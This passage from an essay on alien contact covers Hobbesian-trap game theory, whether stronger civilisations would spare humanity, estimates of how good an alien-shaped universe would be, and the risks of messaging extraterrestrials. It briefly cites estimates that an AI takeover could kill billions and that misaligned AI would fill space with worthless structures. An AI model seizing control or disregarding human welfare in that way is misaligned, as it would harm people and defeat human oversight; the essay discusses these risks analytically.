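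| Hold back | +10 | −100 |

Let *q* be the chance that the others would attack. Holding back is worth 10(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, which is less than the −19.5 expected from attacking only if *q* is above about 27%. This threshold would fall to 10% if retaliation were impossible and rise to 41% if the chance of retaliation were 34%.

But *q* depends on how likely the others think we are to attack. If each side believes the other is more than 27% likely to attack, both will attack, but if each puts the chance at 5%, both will hold back. The payoffs are the same in both cases, and each side's expectation turns out to be right.

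In *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, Kuusela and Roy (2024) ran a computer simulation of two civilisations whose technology improved at different rates. When attacking carried no penalty, the stronger civilisation attacked on about half its turns, even though it gained nothing. Giving the civilisations a slight aversion to attacking made attacks rare.

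They then looked at a strong civilisation that expected a weaker one to overtake it. If both were selfish, the strong one always attacked. If both regarded attacking as a tenth as bad as being destroyed, and each knew this about the other, a strong civilisation that took account of the other's reasoning never attacked. But when it thought there was an even chance that the weaker one was selfish, it attacked in up to 23% of runs. The margin of error on that figure was nearly 25 percentage points, so the result shows at most that uncertainty about the weaker one's values can lead the strong one to attack.

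Kuusela and Roy reach a gloomier result than Korhonen partly because their model leaves out retaliation by survivors and outdated information, both of which his argument relies on. Their model assumes that an attack arrives at once and always destroys a weaker target completely. This fits neighbours on one planet better than civilisations hundreds of light years apart.

The philosopher Steven Firth thinks the Hobbesian trap is the wrong way to approach first contact. As Koberlein reports, Firth argues that people fall into the trap because they would rather be safe than sorry, instead of considering what they could gain. We would also know quite a lot about any aliens we met. They would have evolved in the same universe, they must have cooperated to develop technology, and if they travelled here, they have probably overcome serious problems of their own. Firth's "axioms of first contact"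 are roughly that communication is possible, that we should be cautious but hopeful, and that contact is unlikely to threaten our existence.

The last axiom assumes much of what is in dispute. If the aliens were as likely to attack as not, peaceful contact would have to be worth more than 61 in the example above, or over three fifths as much as our whole civilisation, to justify holding back. Considering the gains therefore helps only if we already think an attack fairly unlikely. Firth's evidence for that is the aliens' history of cooperation, but a species can cooperate and still attack outsiders, as chimpanzees do when they band together to kill their neighbours.

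Even so, deterrence and trade together are reasonable grounds for expecting peace between civilisations of similar strength. Soares likewise expects many aliens to trade with a humanity strong enough to resist them. They could do so without liking us, as long as they found a bargain that left them better off than a war would and both sides were able to keep to it.

### When one side is far stronger

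Two civilisations that meet by chance are unlikely to be evenly matched. Baum and colleagues expect any aliens we meet to be far ahead of us, since our technology is young and we can't yet travel between the stars. We would almost certainly lose a fight with them, and might not survive as a civilisation.

The gap in power between humanity and older civilisations might not last for ever. Korhonen assumes that technology eventually runs into practical limits, and if it does, a civilisation a billion years old may be little stronger than one ten million years old. Soares puts the nearest aliens more than 100 million light years away, which would give humanity plenty of time to catch up before meeting them, if it survives and keeps developing. He gives a humanity that somehow never built superintelligent AI a 50% chance of eventually falling to aliens and a 30% chance of falling to their runaway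 machines, though he describes these numbers as rough and unstable.

Korhonen argues that very powerful aliens shouldn't attack us either, because a civilisation that can't be hurt has no security to gain by destroying us, and one that can be hurt has to fear retaliation. But we might be harmless to some aliens today and dangerous to them in a thousand years, especially if we built a machine with goals that clashed with theirs. They would then have both a motive to attack and a period in which to do it safely. Korhonen's best reply is that this period might be over by the time their weapons got here. That reply works for aliens who first detect us from a distance, but not for aliens who already have a probe in our solar system.

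He also appeals to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Even if aliens could produce every good a thousand times more efficiently than we can, they could still gain by leaving us the work where our disadvantage is smallest.

But the principle of comparative advantage compares trading only with not trading, and not with taking the other party's land. If we could produce one unit of goods a year from Earth's sunlight and aliens could produce a thousand, they could gain at most about one unit a year by trading with us, but about a thousand by replacing us. Horses still had some comparative advantage over tractors, but farmers stopped keeping most horses once the feed cost more than the work was worth.

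Korhonen's argument also applies only to rational attacks. He allows that aliens might consider it a sacred duty to eliminate "inferior" species whatever the risk. Neither trade nor deterrence would help us against a much stronger species like that, so we would have to hope it cared about us a little.

### How much concern is enough?

Even slight concern for our welfare might keep aliens with different values from harming us. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that countries seek power without destroying all their competitors, perhaps partly because they give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. Their argument is about AI, but a powerful alien civilisation might be similarly restrained.

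Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, pressed this point in a 2023 online exchange with Soares. They too were arguing about AI, though both used aliens as examples. Christiano said that humans care, at least slightly, about what other creatures want, even creatures too weak to help or harm us. He argued that another kind of mind might also care slightly. If it controlled enormous resources, leaving us in peace would take perhaps a trillionth of them, so it would kill us for our atoms only if it were almost completely indifferent to us.

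The arithmetic partly supports him. If a civilisation controlled a galaxy of 100 billion stars and set aside a trillionth of it for us, we would get a tenth of what we'd need to keep the whole solar system. But Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and leaving us that much would take about a two-hundred-millionth of the amount set aside.

However, the resources left to us might not be the civilisation's main loss from sparing us. If it thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that we would some day deprive it of a thousandth of its galaxy, its expected loss would be a billionth of the galaxy, a thousand times what it was willing to give up. It could reduce this risk using few resources by letting us survive under guard, watching us and stopping us from building anything dangerous.

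Soares doubted that humans have the kind of concern Christiano described. He might spend five dollars to give all the world's fish what they wanted, but he would rather spend it on satisfying them in a way that eventually turned them into creatures that understood friendship. His concern for fish is mixed with everything else he values, and the fish might not recognise the result as help. The Super Happies in *Three Worlds Collide* care about humans in much the same way.

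Christiano thought this misdescribed ordinary kindness. Most people who tried to help some creatures and found that the creatures hated it would try something else. They would find out that the creatures didn't want to die, and so wouldn't kill them. He thought only some utilitarians, who judge acts by the total welfare they produce, would press on regardless.

Soares answered that well-intentioned people can do great damage when they have power but little wisdom. For example, a teenager with a foolish philosophy might commit to it permanently if someone gave him the means. He thought humans who tried to grant the wishes of very alien creatures would have trouble doing it well by the creatures' own standards. Another participant replied that anyone worried about this could leave the creatures alone.

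That reply is strong where survival is concerned, because it takes very little understanding of an alien to see that it would rather not be killed, even though improving its life takes a great deal.

Other participants doubted that such concern would last. One suspected that a mind that thought about its values for long enough would stop favouring existing creatures over better ones it could create. Christiano considered this a claim about what people would want after long reflection, and he didn't believe they would give up 99% of their kindness to existing creatures. A second participant hated factory farming and wished chickens well, but wouldn't mind a future without chickens. This example is worrying because a species can die out without anyone being cruel to it.

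A third person asked why a mind that is one-trillionth kind shouldn't also be one-trillionth cruel, and enjoy watching its enemies suffer, for example. Christiano agreed that a mind might care about us in ways we would hate, but he objected to the confident prediction that it wouldn't care at all. He thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

As Soares summarised Christiano's reasoning, humans are the only minds of our kind we have seen, and they have this slight concern, so perhaps we should start at about a 50% chance of the next kind of mind having it too. On this reasoning, the accidents of human history might lower that to 10%, but hardly to 0.1%. However, a single case is weak support for the 50% starting figure.

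Christiano's argument is stronger for aliens than for AI, since Soares himself expects evolved beings to have more in common with us than AI does. Aliens might spare us if they had even a trace of one of the twenty features of human values, provided it was the right one and extended beyond their own kind. Soares guesses that many aliens would trade with a strong humanity and kill a weak one, which implies that many lack even that trace or apply it only to one another.

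## Would a universe shaped by aliens be worse by human standards?

Aliens who spare us could still control most of the universe, and might fill it with art and friendship, with heaps of rock, or with misery. Most people would think some of these outcomes much better than others, even if none of them affected anyone on Earth.

Whether aliens would shape the universe worse than humans matters more if they would eventually take whatever space humans leave empty. Buhler (2023) asks whether we have good reasons to prefer that humans rather than aliens colonise our corner of the universe, in *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value*. If aliens would use that space just as well, human extinction would still be a disaster for humans, but it would reduce the value of the distant future much less than people usually suppose.

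### Extrapolated values

A species' current goals are a poor guide to what it would do with a galaxy. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with practices such as slavery and the subjugation of women, and that even the victims often did not see these as wrong. A civilisation with superintelligent advisers and millions of years to think might correct many such mistakes.

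Writers on this question therefore usually compare extrapolated values, which are what a species would want if it knew more and had reflected longer. Yudkowsky calls the human version coherent extrapolated volition and describes it as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wished we were.

Extrapolation corrects mistaken beliefs, but it may not remove differences in values. A species that kills its neighbours because it wrongly thinks they carry a plague would stop once it knew better. The Babyeaters might not stop eating their young, because they already knew they could have fewer and chose to continue.

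We also have to extrapolate the human standard, since people today disagree even about the present. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that many religious believers think most of humanity follows the wrong faith, opponents of abortion count more than 70 million wrongful deaths a year, and socialists see widespread exploitation. These groups would judge an alien civilisation differently. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, often writes as if one moral view were correct, but says that readers who don't believe in moral facts can take this to mean the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection.

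Yudkowsky's proposal starts from all humans, weighted equally. One participant in an online discussion predicted that starting from his own brain alone would give the same answer. He reasoned that space contains enough resources to satisfy his selfish wants almost at once, and that he would want the rest to go to the welfare of others. This seems optimistic, because even generous people might still disagree after reflection, so there could be several human standards instead of one.

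If human extrapolated values are the standard, a universe that fully realises them is the best possible by definition, and one shaped by aliens can at best equal it. It is less obvious how much worse the aliens' universe would be, or whether it would be better than nothing.

### Soares's odds

In 2022 Soares estimated what would happen if a random evolved species took over all the space that humans could otherwise have reached. He assumed that the species had built superintelligent AI and kept control of it, although he guessed that a third of technological species fail to. He gave seven categories of outcome, ordered from best to worst, odds of 1 : 1 : 40 : 20 : 25 : 5 : about 0.

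He also gave odds of 10 : 50 : 2 : 5 : 5 : 1 : about 0 for a scenario in which humans somehow never build superintelligence and no aliens conquer them. The table converts both sets of odds to percentages.

| Outcome | Meaning | Aliens with superintelligence | Humans without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 1% | 14% |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling space with glorious human civilisations whose people lead richer, safer lives than ours | 1% | 68% |
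| Pretty good | Less than that, but at least as good as filling space with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 43% | 3% |
| Conscious meh | Less than that, but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 22% | 7% |
| Unconscious meh | The same, but with little or no conscious experience | 27% | 7% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 5% | 1% |
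| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physics allows | about 0 | about 0 |

Soares's odds are about what aliens would do with the space they take. In his scenario, humans might otherwise have had that space, but the odds apply equally well to galaxies that humans could never have reached. Soares calls the numbers off-the-cuff, and they are not based on a model.

He expects much worse from misaligned AI. He thinks it would, by default, fill the space it controlled with "molecular squiggles", which are tiny, pointless structures. That outcome belongs in the "unconscious meh" row, to which he gives only a 27% probability for aliens. He is about 90% confident that if someone produced hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs, fewer than one in a hundred would be conscious.

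By Soares's odds, aliens have about a 46% chance of making a universe that is at least pretty good, and about a 5% chance of making one that is worse than nothing. His best guess is that alien rule would be much better than an empty universe. Soares is also a leading defender of the fragility of value, but the two views are compatible because fragility concerns how much value a future loses compared with the best possible one. A future could lose 99.9% of that value and still contain trillions of happy lives. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* makes the same point about human futures. A world that achieved only a tiny fraction of what was possible could still be far better than ours and contain real joy and freedom.

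Whether a universe ruled by aliens is better on average than an empty one also depends on how good the good outcomes are and how bad the bad ones are. Suppose, for illustration, that a strong utopia is worth 1,000, a weak utopia 100, a pretty good outcome 1, and either kind of meh nothing. The good outcomes then add about 12.4 to the average, and about 10 of that comes from the 1% chance of a strong utopia. The average would fall below zero only if a weak dystopia were worth less than about −230. Someone who thinks that intense suffering matters far more than happiness might well rate it that low, and would then prefer an empty universe.

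Soares thinks value falls by a large factor at each step from humans with friendly superintelligence to humans without it, then to aliens, and then to misaligned AI. He says this would probably hold even excluding aliens who are sadists or who want something like paperclips. If each step were a factor of ten, aliens would achieve 1% of the value that humans with friendly superintelligence could.

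Moorhouse and MacAskill define amounts of value by gambles. On their definition, a future is worth half as much as another if you would be equally happy with the first for certain or with a 50% chance of the second and a 50% chance of extinction. Saying that an alien future is worth 1% of the best human one is therefore a strong claim. It implies that you should be willing to swap a guaranteed alien future for any chance above 1% of the best human future, even though the universe would otherwise be empty. Many people would hesitate to give up a galaxy of flourishing aliens on those terms. If they still hesitate after thinking about it, they value the alien future at more than 1% of the best human one.

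### Shared values can make things worse

Soares thinks that the more an alien civilisation's values overlap with ours, the better or worse the outcome could be by our standards. Aliens with nothing in common with us would produce little that we cared about, good or bad, while aliens who shared many of our values might fill their galaxies with friendship or with revenge. Humans show that a species can be both conscious and sadistic. Soares guesses that such aliens are fairly rare and that overlap does more good than harm, but he isn't confident, because humans are his only example.

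*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (Riché, 2025) collects earlier opinions. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, thought humans are probably more compassionate than a random alien species. He also suggested that the minds our descendants create might contain more of what we count as suffering, because they would be built more like ours. Anthony DiGiovanni agreed that beings with values unrelated to ours would tend to create less that we value and less that we hate. But he suspected the difference in what we hate might be small, because a terrible outcome needs fewer ingredients than a wonderful one. If so, an alien civilisation might create none of the good things on Frankena's list and still produce a great deal of pain.

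An alien civilisation could make the universe worse than an empty one without being cruel. In the discussion of an essay by Christiano, a commenter argued that a superintelligence might create vast numbers of workers able to suffer, if pain was the most efficient way to direct them. The commenter was thinking of AI, but an alien civilisation that was indifferent to its workers' welfare could do the same.

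### A civilisation with nobody home

Soares doubts that most advanced aliens are conscious. If his understanding of consciousness has no huge mistakes, he puts the odds that many advanced species are conscious, rather than few, at one to two or one to three. He thinks there is about a one in four chance that he has made such a mistake, and doesn't know what to expect if he has. The overall chance that consciousness is common among advanced aliens could therefore be from about 19% to 50%.

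To show that a process can steer the world without feeling anything, he imagines a time machine that performs random actions and then checks whether a chosen outcome has happened. If it hasn't, the machine resets time and tries other actions. A machine set to produce a universe full of paperclips would keep resetting until it got one, including factories and defences against interference. This would look like brilliant planning from outside, but no part of the machine thinks or plans.

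Nobody can build such a machine, and evolution had to work with brains. The commenter on Christiano's essay cited a US National Research Council committee that concluded people should consider at least all vertebrates capable of pain. Pain may be that widespread because it is the simplest way to make an animal avoid damage. If so, it might well have evolved on other planets too.

Soares thinks people are too quick to infer feeling from behaviour. If what mattered morally were silently telling yourself "I sneezed" after every sneeze, a dog's sneeze wouldn't show that the dog did this, because the silent remark isn't what makes dogs sneeze. Similarly, an alien might pull its limb out of a fire without feeling anything. He adds that people readily see minds where there are none, such as in a comic strip's stick figure. This is a good reason not to assume that aliens are conscious, but it gives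 no reason to think that consciousness is rare.

The doubt affects how we should read his table. He divides aliens roughly into "brethren", whose strange projects we would be right to celebrate, and species that turn galaxies into something worthless. He guesses that unconscious brethren are the most common kind. He finds it plausible that humans, on reflection, would much prefer a universe full of evolved creatures pursuing their projects to an empty one, even if none of those creatures felt anything.

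Many people would disagree. Hedonists, who think that only good and bad experiences matter, would see no value in a civilisation without experience, however rich its history. If half the outcomes that Soares rates as "pretty good" were of this kind, a hedonist would move them to the "unconscious meh" row. The chance of a result at least "pretty good" would then fall from 46% to 24%.

### A narrow target for humans too

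Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that even a future most people would be delighted with could fall far short of what was possible. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, science continues and the Earth is a natural paradise.

They then look for single flaws that could cost such a world most of its potential value. It might be too small, since a galaxy of flourishing people could be billions of times more valuable than one solar system. Its members might own conscious digital beings and treat them as software. The world's members might also misunderstand what makes a life go well. They could fill space with constant bliss and neglect friendship and knowledge that also matter, or pursue those things when only bliss matters.

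The essay calls a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best feasible one. It concludes that, on most plausible moral views, only a narrow range of futures qualifies. One way to see why is to treat the value of a future as the product of many factors. With ten factors, a civilisation that scores 90% on each achieves about 35% of the best possible value, and one that scores 50% on each achieves about 0.1%.

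*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* extends this to hundreds of factors, in which case the average future might have only about 10^-20 times the value of a near-best one. An average score of 80% on each of 200 independent factors is enough to make the value that small. This result depends heavily on multiplying the factors together. If they were added instead, a civilisation that scored 80% on each would achieve 80% of the possible value, however many factors there were.

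Aliens seem less likely to answer these questions as we would like, because they would not start from our values. But humans might answer them badly too. MacAskill expects a future in which humanity survives to be less than a tenth as good as the best feasible one. If humans would achieve 10% of the best feasible value and aliens 1%, a human future would be ten times as good as an alien one. It would be a hundred times as good only if humans achieved the best feasible future.

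Some human standards are also much easier to satisfy. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe an "easygoing liberalism" on which it is enough that people have plenty and can live as they choose. If that is right, any alien civilisation whose members lived freely and comfortably might do nearly as well as a human one. Moorhouse and MacAskill also mention the view that people should leave most of space untouched as a permanent nature reserve. Its supporters would object to both alien and human settlers.

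### Christiano's unfamiliar successors

In a 2018 essay, Christiano gave a reason to value strangers more highly. He asked when an AI that was not trying to do what humans want would still be a good successor to humanity, but his main example is about evolved beings. In it, someone simulates a planet like Earth and lets evolution run until it produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours. The simulated people then learn about the real world and take charge of it.

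Christiano finds the golden rule very compelling and applies it in his example. Rather than risk extinction, we could hand control to a simulated civilisation, but only if it would do the same for others in our position. We would be running the simulation, so we could test this by watching how its people behaved. If every decent civilisation followed the rule, those that failed to build safe AI could be succeeded by others that cared about them.

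A commenter pointed out that giving control to a civilisation that would hand it to anybody is no better than giving it to a random one. The recipient has to choose carefully too, and so does whoever it might choose, so each civilisation has to predict the judgement of others. The commenter doubted that we could do this accurately, since we understand so little about how alien societies would develop. Christiano thought prediction would be easier than that, because anyone able to rerun evolution could also test how the simulated people behaved under many different conditions.

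We can't test real aliens like this, but the example suggests that whether they share our tastes may matter less than whether they would treat a stranger's future as they would want strangers to treat theirs.

Another reader objected that if we are glad to hand the universe to a civilisation because it is kind, its values must match ours at a deeper level, so we aren't valuing a mind with different values. This is largely a dispute about the word "aligned". Christiano used it narrowly, for an AI that is trying to do what its users want, and a kind alien civilisation need not be trying to do anything for us. But the reader was right that our approval depends on some shared value, even if the aliens' music, bodies and ambitions are nothing like ours.

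Christiano didn't think a successor would produce much of value by accident. He argued that if we aren't happy in principle for a being to get what it wants, a chance overlap between its goals and ours probably won't make us like the results. A species that built billions of conscious machines for its own purposes might give some of them pleasant lives without trying to. According to *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, Christiano still preferred an aligned AI to an unaligned one that might be a good successor, mainly because an aligned AI would leave more options open.

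*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that people rate unfamiliar successors too low because they picture a paperclip maximiser. Its evidence, an informal Twitter poll, is weak, but the warning is worth taking seriously for aliens too. Whether people expect an alien universe to be worthless or full of joy will depend on whether they imagine rock heaps or the Super Happies.

### Are civilisations interchangeable?

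Riché considers a more radical possibility, that a space-faring civilisation founded by humans would produce about as much value per unit of resources as any other. He calls this the Civ-Similarity Hypothesis and pairs it with the Civ-Saturation Hypothesis, the claim that space-faring civilisations will take most of the available resources whether or not humans do.

Suppose human civilisation would create value *h* from each unit of resources, aliens would create *a*, and aliens would take a share *s* of our resources if we never used them. What the universe gains from humanity spreading through space, per unit of resources, is then

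h − sa

Riché claims in the title of a later post that other civilisations would recover at least 84% of our cosmic resources. If *s* is 0.84, the gain is only 16% of *h* if aliens do as well as we would, but more than 99% if they do a hundredth as well. Even if aliens would settle nearly all the space we left, our absence could still deprive the universe of most of the value that space might have held.

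One reason to expect similar results is that civilisations may converge if only a few kinds of species ever become able to cross space. Riché also suggests that we may know too little about the far future to predict whether humans or aliens would do better. In that case, our best estimates for the two should be about equal, even though the civilisations themselves could be very different.

Because the standards are human, our descendants are more likely than aliens to meet them if there are no moral facts for every species to find, just as your future self is more likely than a stranger to like your favourite books. Riché lists this as an argument against the hypothesis, along with the possibility that human values depend on our brains and culture. The advantage may be small if competition or mistakes will change our descendants' values before they settle other stars, but assuming that there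 is none would need a separate argument.

Humanity's record doesn't show whether aliens, if they differed from us, would do better or worse by human standards. DiGiovanni noted that people have extended moral concern from their tribes to other humans and partly to animals, but have also committed genocide and built factory farms. Tomasik thought that bonobos in our place might have become more compassionate than we are, and chimpanzees less so. In 2023 MacAskill said it was reasonable to believe that alien civilisations would produce similar value to ours, but he did not say that he believed it himself.

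### Is it parochial to prefer human values?

Someone might object that judging alien galaxies by human standards is a kind of prejudice. A person who admires other cultures doesn't rank them by how closely they resemble her own, and perhaps we should take the same attitude to other species.

Soares accepts much of this. He hopes that humans will meet aliens who strain our ideas of what is good, and thinks this would be better than being alone, even though it would leave us with less space. But he argues that concern for all minds, which he calls cosmopolitan value, is itself a human value. Humans can care about aliens for their own sake even though the caring happens in human brains, just as a citizen can sincerely reject nationalism while still belonging to a nation.

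Soares gives the example of a species of ant-people who would gladly kill us and lay eggs in our corpses, and who keep the peace only because we are too strong to attack. Humans might still be fond of them and wish them well. Suppose the ant-people are about to wipe out the Fuzzies, a gentle species on a planet inside their territory. If we treated every value system as equally good, we would have no reason to object. He thinks we should bargain for the Fuzzies' safety, and shouldn't care less about them just because the ant-people don't care at all. A cosmopolitan who wants every mind to do well therefore has to prefer some value systems to others.

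He also denies that there is a neutral standard to use instead. If a pile of sand on some planet happened to spell out a value system in Morse code, we would have no reason to adopt it. A moral realist would answer that moral truths are nothing like patterns in sand. If realism is true, aliens might understand those truths better than we do, and a universe that looked bad to us might really be good. Even then, we could recognise our mistake only by using our own reasoning.

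This is a good answer to the charge of selfishness, but it doesn't rule out bias. People may overrate human futures because they picture human virtues clearly and alien ones hardly at all. An alien philosopher could make the same argument, that her species values concern for all minds and so galaxies would be better off if her species controlled them. If both species really had that concern, each should be fairly content with how the other ran its galaxies, and they would disagree mostly about details such as art.

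Soares expects the details to matter a great deal, because "concern for all minds" sounds simple but involves many separate demands. If humans held three times as much space as an alien neighbour, he doubts that they should give up a third of it to make the shares equal. He thinks fairness matters a lot to humans, but that in most cases such a gift would lose more value than the fairness would add. He would want much more thought before anyone made that decision final.

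## Does the argument tell against sending messages to aliens?

Contact with aliens may be millions of years away, if it ever happens, but anyone with a powerful enough radio transmitter can already choose to send a message to the stars. This practice is called Active SETI or METI (messaging extraterrestrial intelligence). Ordinary SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, involves only listening. If nearly all aliens are unfriendly, sending messages looks reckless.

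### Late help and late harm

The 2010 LessWrong post that answered Hawking argued against sending messages without claiming that most aliens are unfriendly. Radio signals take a long time to cross space, and ships take far longer. The author expected that humans would have died out or solved their biggest problems themselves by the time friendly aliens could help, whereas an attack would be a catastrophe whenever it came.

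Suppose late help is worth +1 and destruction −100. If aliens are equally likely to be friendly or unfriendly, contact is worth −49.5 on average. More than 99% of aliens would have to be friendly for the average to be positive. If a button could have stopped Active SETI until further notice, the author would have pushed it.

The author had no idea how likely a signal was to cause human extinction, but thought that a chance of one in a billion or more would justify some effort to warn people, and that if the chance was much lower, other dangers deserved the attention. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone amounts to eight deaths on average, not counting anyone who might have lived later.

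However, delay reduces the harm as well as the help, which weakens the argument. If humans have already died out when the aliens arrive, an attack would kill nobody. If humans have solved their biggest problems, they may also be able to defend themselves. Help could also come first, because friendly aliens could send knowledge by radio at the speed of light, while attackers would probably have to send something slower. One commenter under the post thought there might be a reason to attempt contact if communication was practical but travel was not. Even so, some of the asymmetry remains, because extinction is permanent, while a civilisation that misses out on help is no worse off than before.

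### How much the share of unfriendly aliens matters

In *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space*, Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues (2012) calculate the value of sending a message as the chance that aliens detect it times the average value of their response, plus any side benefits, such as public education, minus the cost. They decline to put numbers on the chance of detection or the value of the response, because they consider such numbers pure speculation.

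Let *u* be the share of alien civilisations that are unfriendly. Let *s* be the chance that a message reaches a civilisation that didn't know about us and that would, if it was unfriendly, respond by destroying us. The chance that the message leads to humanity's destruction is then *s* × *u*.

| Chance that the signal makes the difference (*s*) | 20% unfriendly | 50% unfriendly | Nearly all unfriendly |
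|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 5 trillion | 1 in 2 trillion | 1 in a trillion |

Someone who starts at even odds and is then completely convinced by the argument from possible values moves one column to the right, which doubles the risk. The argument can't raise the risk further, because a share can't exceed 100%. The rows differ by factors of a thousand or a million, and *s* is zero if nobody is within range. Whatever aliens are like, the risk is far above the post's threshold in the top row and far below it in the bottom row.

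The share of aliens that are unfriendly matters more when we ask whether sending would do more good than harm, because the chance of reaching anyone new multiplies the benefits and harms equally. Suppose friendly aliens who heard us would certainly give help that was a hundredth as good as extinction would be bad, and unfriendly ones would have one chance in a thousand of destroying us. Sending would then do good on average as long as fewer than about 91% of aliens were unfriendly. The argument from possible values therefore counts against sending mainly because it makes help unlikely.

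Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, claims to prove that nobody can settle before contact whether it would be good or bad. He restates the question as one about whether a certain computer program ever stops, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no single method can answer that for every program. But restating a question this way doesn't show that it is undecidable. We can also restate an easy question, such as whether 91 is prime, as one about whether a program stops, if the program stops only when it finds a divisor other than 1 and 91. To prove his question undecidable, Haqq-Misra would have to show the reverse, that an answer to it would tell us which programs stop.

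His practical point doesn't depend on the proof. Short of finding aliens, it is hard to see what astronomers could learn about how aliens would treat us, so a ban on sending "until we know more" would in effect last until a search succeeded. He describes three policies. We could assume that contact would be harmful and stay silent, assume that it would be beneficial and start sending, or assume that the good and bad possibilities cancel out and let people search and send at their own expense until one or the other worked. The third policy also rests on a guess, because it assumes an average value for contact of exactly zero. Ignorance supports that number no better than any other, and no better than it supports giving friendly and unfriendly aliens a probability of one half each.

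### Caballero's estimate

The best-known attempt to calculate the danger is by Caballero (2022), in *Estimating the prevalence of malicious extraterrestrial civilizations*. Caballero, a doctoral student in conflict resolution, asked how likely humans would be to invade an inhabited planet once they could reach one, and took that as his estimate for aliens. His calculation has four steps:

1. He counted the invasions that 51 countries launched between 1915 and 2022. He multiplied each country's share of the total by its share of world military spending, then averaged over all 195 countries. This gave 0.026%, which he raised to 0.028% to be cautious.
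2. Over about fifty years, invasions became rarer by 1.15% a year while energy use grew by 2.24% a year. If both trends continue, humans will use 10^16 watts in about 260 years, the level at which he expects travel to nearby stars. The chance of invasion will by then have fallen to 0.0014%.
3. He multiplied this by 15,785, a high estimate of the number of civilisations in the galaxy, and got 0.22 malicious civilisations able to travel between stars.
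4. He spread these over the galaxy's 40 billion or more potentially habitable planets, and gave the chance that a planet we message has a malicious civilisation as 5.52E-8 %, or about one in 1.8 billion.

The press reported a different number, as in Vice's *There Are 4 ‘Malicious Extraterrestrial Civilizations’ in Milky Way, Researcher Estimates*. The four comes from skipping the second step and taking 0.028% of 15,785 civilisations, which is 4.42. That would be the number of malicious civilisations if all 15,785 were like humanity today. Caballero told Vice that he had left this estimate out of the paper partly because a civilisation like ours can't travel to another civilisation's planet.

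The last step contains an arithmetic error, as dividing 0.22 by 40 billion gives about 5.5E-10 %, a hundredth of the figure he states. He also says that we could send 18 messages before the risk matched that of an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs, but this compares a risk per message with a risk per year.

The first step is a more serious problem, because it uses only each country's share of the invasions and doesn't measure how often countries invade one another. If every country had invaded ten times as often, the shares would be the same, and so would the 0.026%.

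Caballero doesn't test the argument from possible values, because he assumes from the start that aliens behave like human states. Even a perfect count of human wars wouldn't test that assumption. He conceded to Vice that aliens might lack our empathy. States also fight rivals of roughly their own kind, who can often retaliate. Lists of invasions leave out how people treat the frogs in a marsh they are draining, which may be a better model of how a far stronger civilisation would treat us.

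### Would they find us anyway?

A commenter on the 2010 post thought that any superintelligent machine interested in our universe would spread in every direction whether or not it had heard from us. The commenter wrote that expecting it to need a broadcast was like expecting "poorly hidden aliens on flying saucers". Another pointed out that such a machine would need few resources to leave a radio detector in every solar system.

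This is a good reply for expansionist civilisations, though a message might bring them here sooner. It doesn't cover a civilisation that stays at home and would attack only if it learned of a possible rival, perhaps for fear of being attacked first. A signal is dangerous mainly if it reaches aliens who don't yet know about us, could get here, and would have a motive to harm us if they knew. That group may be small, but we know nothing about its size.

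Other defenders of sending say that Earth is already easy to find. Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025), in *Earth Detecting Earth*, calculated how far away a civilisation could detect us with the same instruments we have now or plan to build.

| What they would detect | Greatest distance in light years |
|---|---|
| Planetary radar, which bounces signals off planets and asteroids | 12,000 |
| Transmissions from NASA's Deep Space Network to its spacecraft | 65 |
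| Nitrogen dioxide pollution | 5.7 |
| Mobile phone networks | 4 |
| City lights | 0.036 |

Nobody with instruments like ours could detect our city lights or phone networks from even the nearest star, 4.2 light years away. The radar signals will be detectable at 12,000 light years, but Sheikh and colleagues note that they haven't had time to get that far. They also travel in narrow beams, which Haqq-Misra and colleagues compare to pins in a pincushion, with empty space between them. The strongest transmitter, the radar at the Arecibo Observatory in Puerto Rico, was lost when the telescope collapsed in 2020.

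Aliens anywhere in the galaxy with better telescopes than ours could have detected life on Earth long ago. Oxygen has been building up in our atmosphere for about 2.4 billion years, and it changes the light that Earth reflects. If a nearby civilisation habitually destroyed living planets, it has had plenty of time to destroy this one. Our survival is weaker evidence against such a civilisation than it seems, though, since we couldn't be asking the question if Earth had been destroyed. Oxygen also doesn't reveal technology, so aliens who worry only about technological rivals, and who live more than about 100 light years away, would have had no reason to notice us yet.

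How much a message adds to the risk depends on how far away it can be detected. Haqq-Misra and colleagues estimate that a civilisation with a square kilometre of radio antennas could pick up narrow radar signals from Arecibo at 200,000 light years. The same antennas could detect messages from Lone Signal, a project that beamed greetings from the public into space, only within 1.5 light years. Lone Signal's parent company paid for the study, but the comparison rests on the transmitters' power, direction and bandwidth, which anyone can check. Messages this weak are harmless because nobody is likely to receive them.

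A powerful narrow signal sent for decades would be different, and only that kind of signal has a reasonable chance of an answer. Anyone who argues that messages are safe because Earth is already visible has to explain why they are worth sending. *Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020) argues that deliberate messages don't uniquely increase the risk, even if the aliens who receive them are hostile. But deliberate messages are also the easiest of Earth's signals to give up because, as the paper notes, they are the only ones entirely under our control.

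### The costs of silence

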